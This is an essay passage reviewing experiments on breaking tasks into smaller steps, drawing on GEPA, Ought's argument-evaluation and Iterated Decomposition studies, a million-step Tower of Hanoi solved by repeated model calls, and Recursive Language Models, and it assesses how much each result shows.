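An experiment with language models resembles one part of this plan. In *GEPA* (2025), Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues had a model attempt tasks, reflect in writing on what went wrong, and revise its own instructions. This method outperformed reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters according to how well it does, by up to 20 per cent and needed as few as a thirty-fifth of the attempts.

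A system can sometimes do better by storing what it learns from experience as text than by storing it in parameters. But the model already had an enormous amount of knowledge, and the text only had to direct how it used that knowledge. This is closer to giving a trained nurse a better checklist than to teaching nursing from the beginning. Reinforcement learning might do better with many more attempts.

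### Ought's experiments and later tests

Ought tested some of these ideas with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the other steps or the full review, and judged whether that step was valid. The researchers then combined these judgements.

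This identified some of the false claims, because the arguments for them contained steps that participants found implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps. For example, if people judge each step correctly 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will judge all five steps of an argument correctly only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

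Workers with little time must also spend much of it catching up. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes, so it would take about 270 workers to read a million-word textbook once. They would then have to summarise it for others without knowing which details would matter. Some critics of HCH thought that a scientist in such a tree might need a week to absorb the earlier work before she could add anything. Christiano replied that people can divide up anything they have formalised, and he asked for examples of understanding that can't be divided this way.

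Ought later worked with language models instead of people. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Justin Reppert and colleagues split questions about research papers into smaller tasks, looked at where the model went wrong, and improved the tasks that had caused the mistakes. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent for describing the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 53 to 70 per cent for judging how well participants had kept to a treatment.

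These are large gains on useful questions, but the answers were in the papers. The model had to find and interpret a passage, which is much easier to divide into subquestions than an impression nobody has written down. People also inspected the failures and redesigned the subquestions, so part of the improvement came from their skill.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, took decomposition much further. The researchers used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model and repeated the call until one answer had come up sufficiently more often than any other. The system completed the puzzle without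 a mistake.

Repeating the calls keeps errors from building up, as long as wrong answers are usually in the minority. Repetition would not have helped Riley's interviewers, because he would have given the same mistaken answer each time they asked whether the missile had accelerated. Meyerson and colleagues also told the model which strategy to follow. People supplied the outline, as they did for Shapiro's endgames, but here they also supplied the rule for each step.

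In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab let a model choose its own subquestions. The model can use a program to search a very long text and cut it up, and it can call copies of itself to read the pieces, like the workers with pointers in Ought's taxonomy. The researchers report that this works on texts up to about 100 times longer than the model could otherwise take in, and that it also improves answers on many shorter texts.

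That removes the need for a human to write the outline, at least for these tasks. But the text again contained the information, and each copy of the model worked on its piece with everything it had learned in training. A harder test would give a library of master games to such a system, or to a team of club chess players with 15 minutes each, and then compare the system's or team's moves in new positions with a master's. The team should also have to beat a single club player who has the same library and the team's total time.
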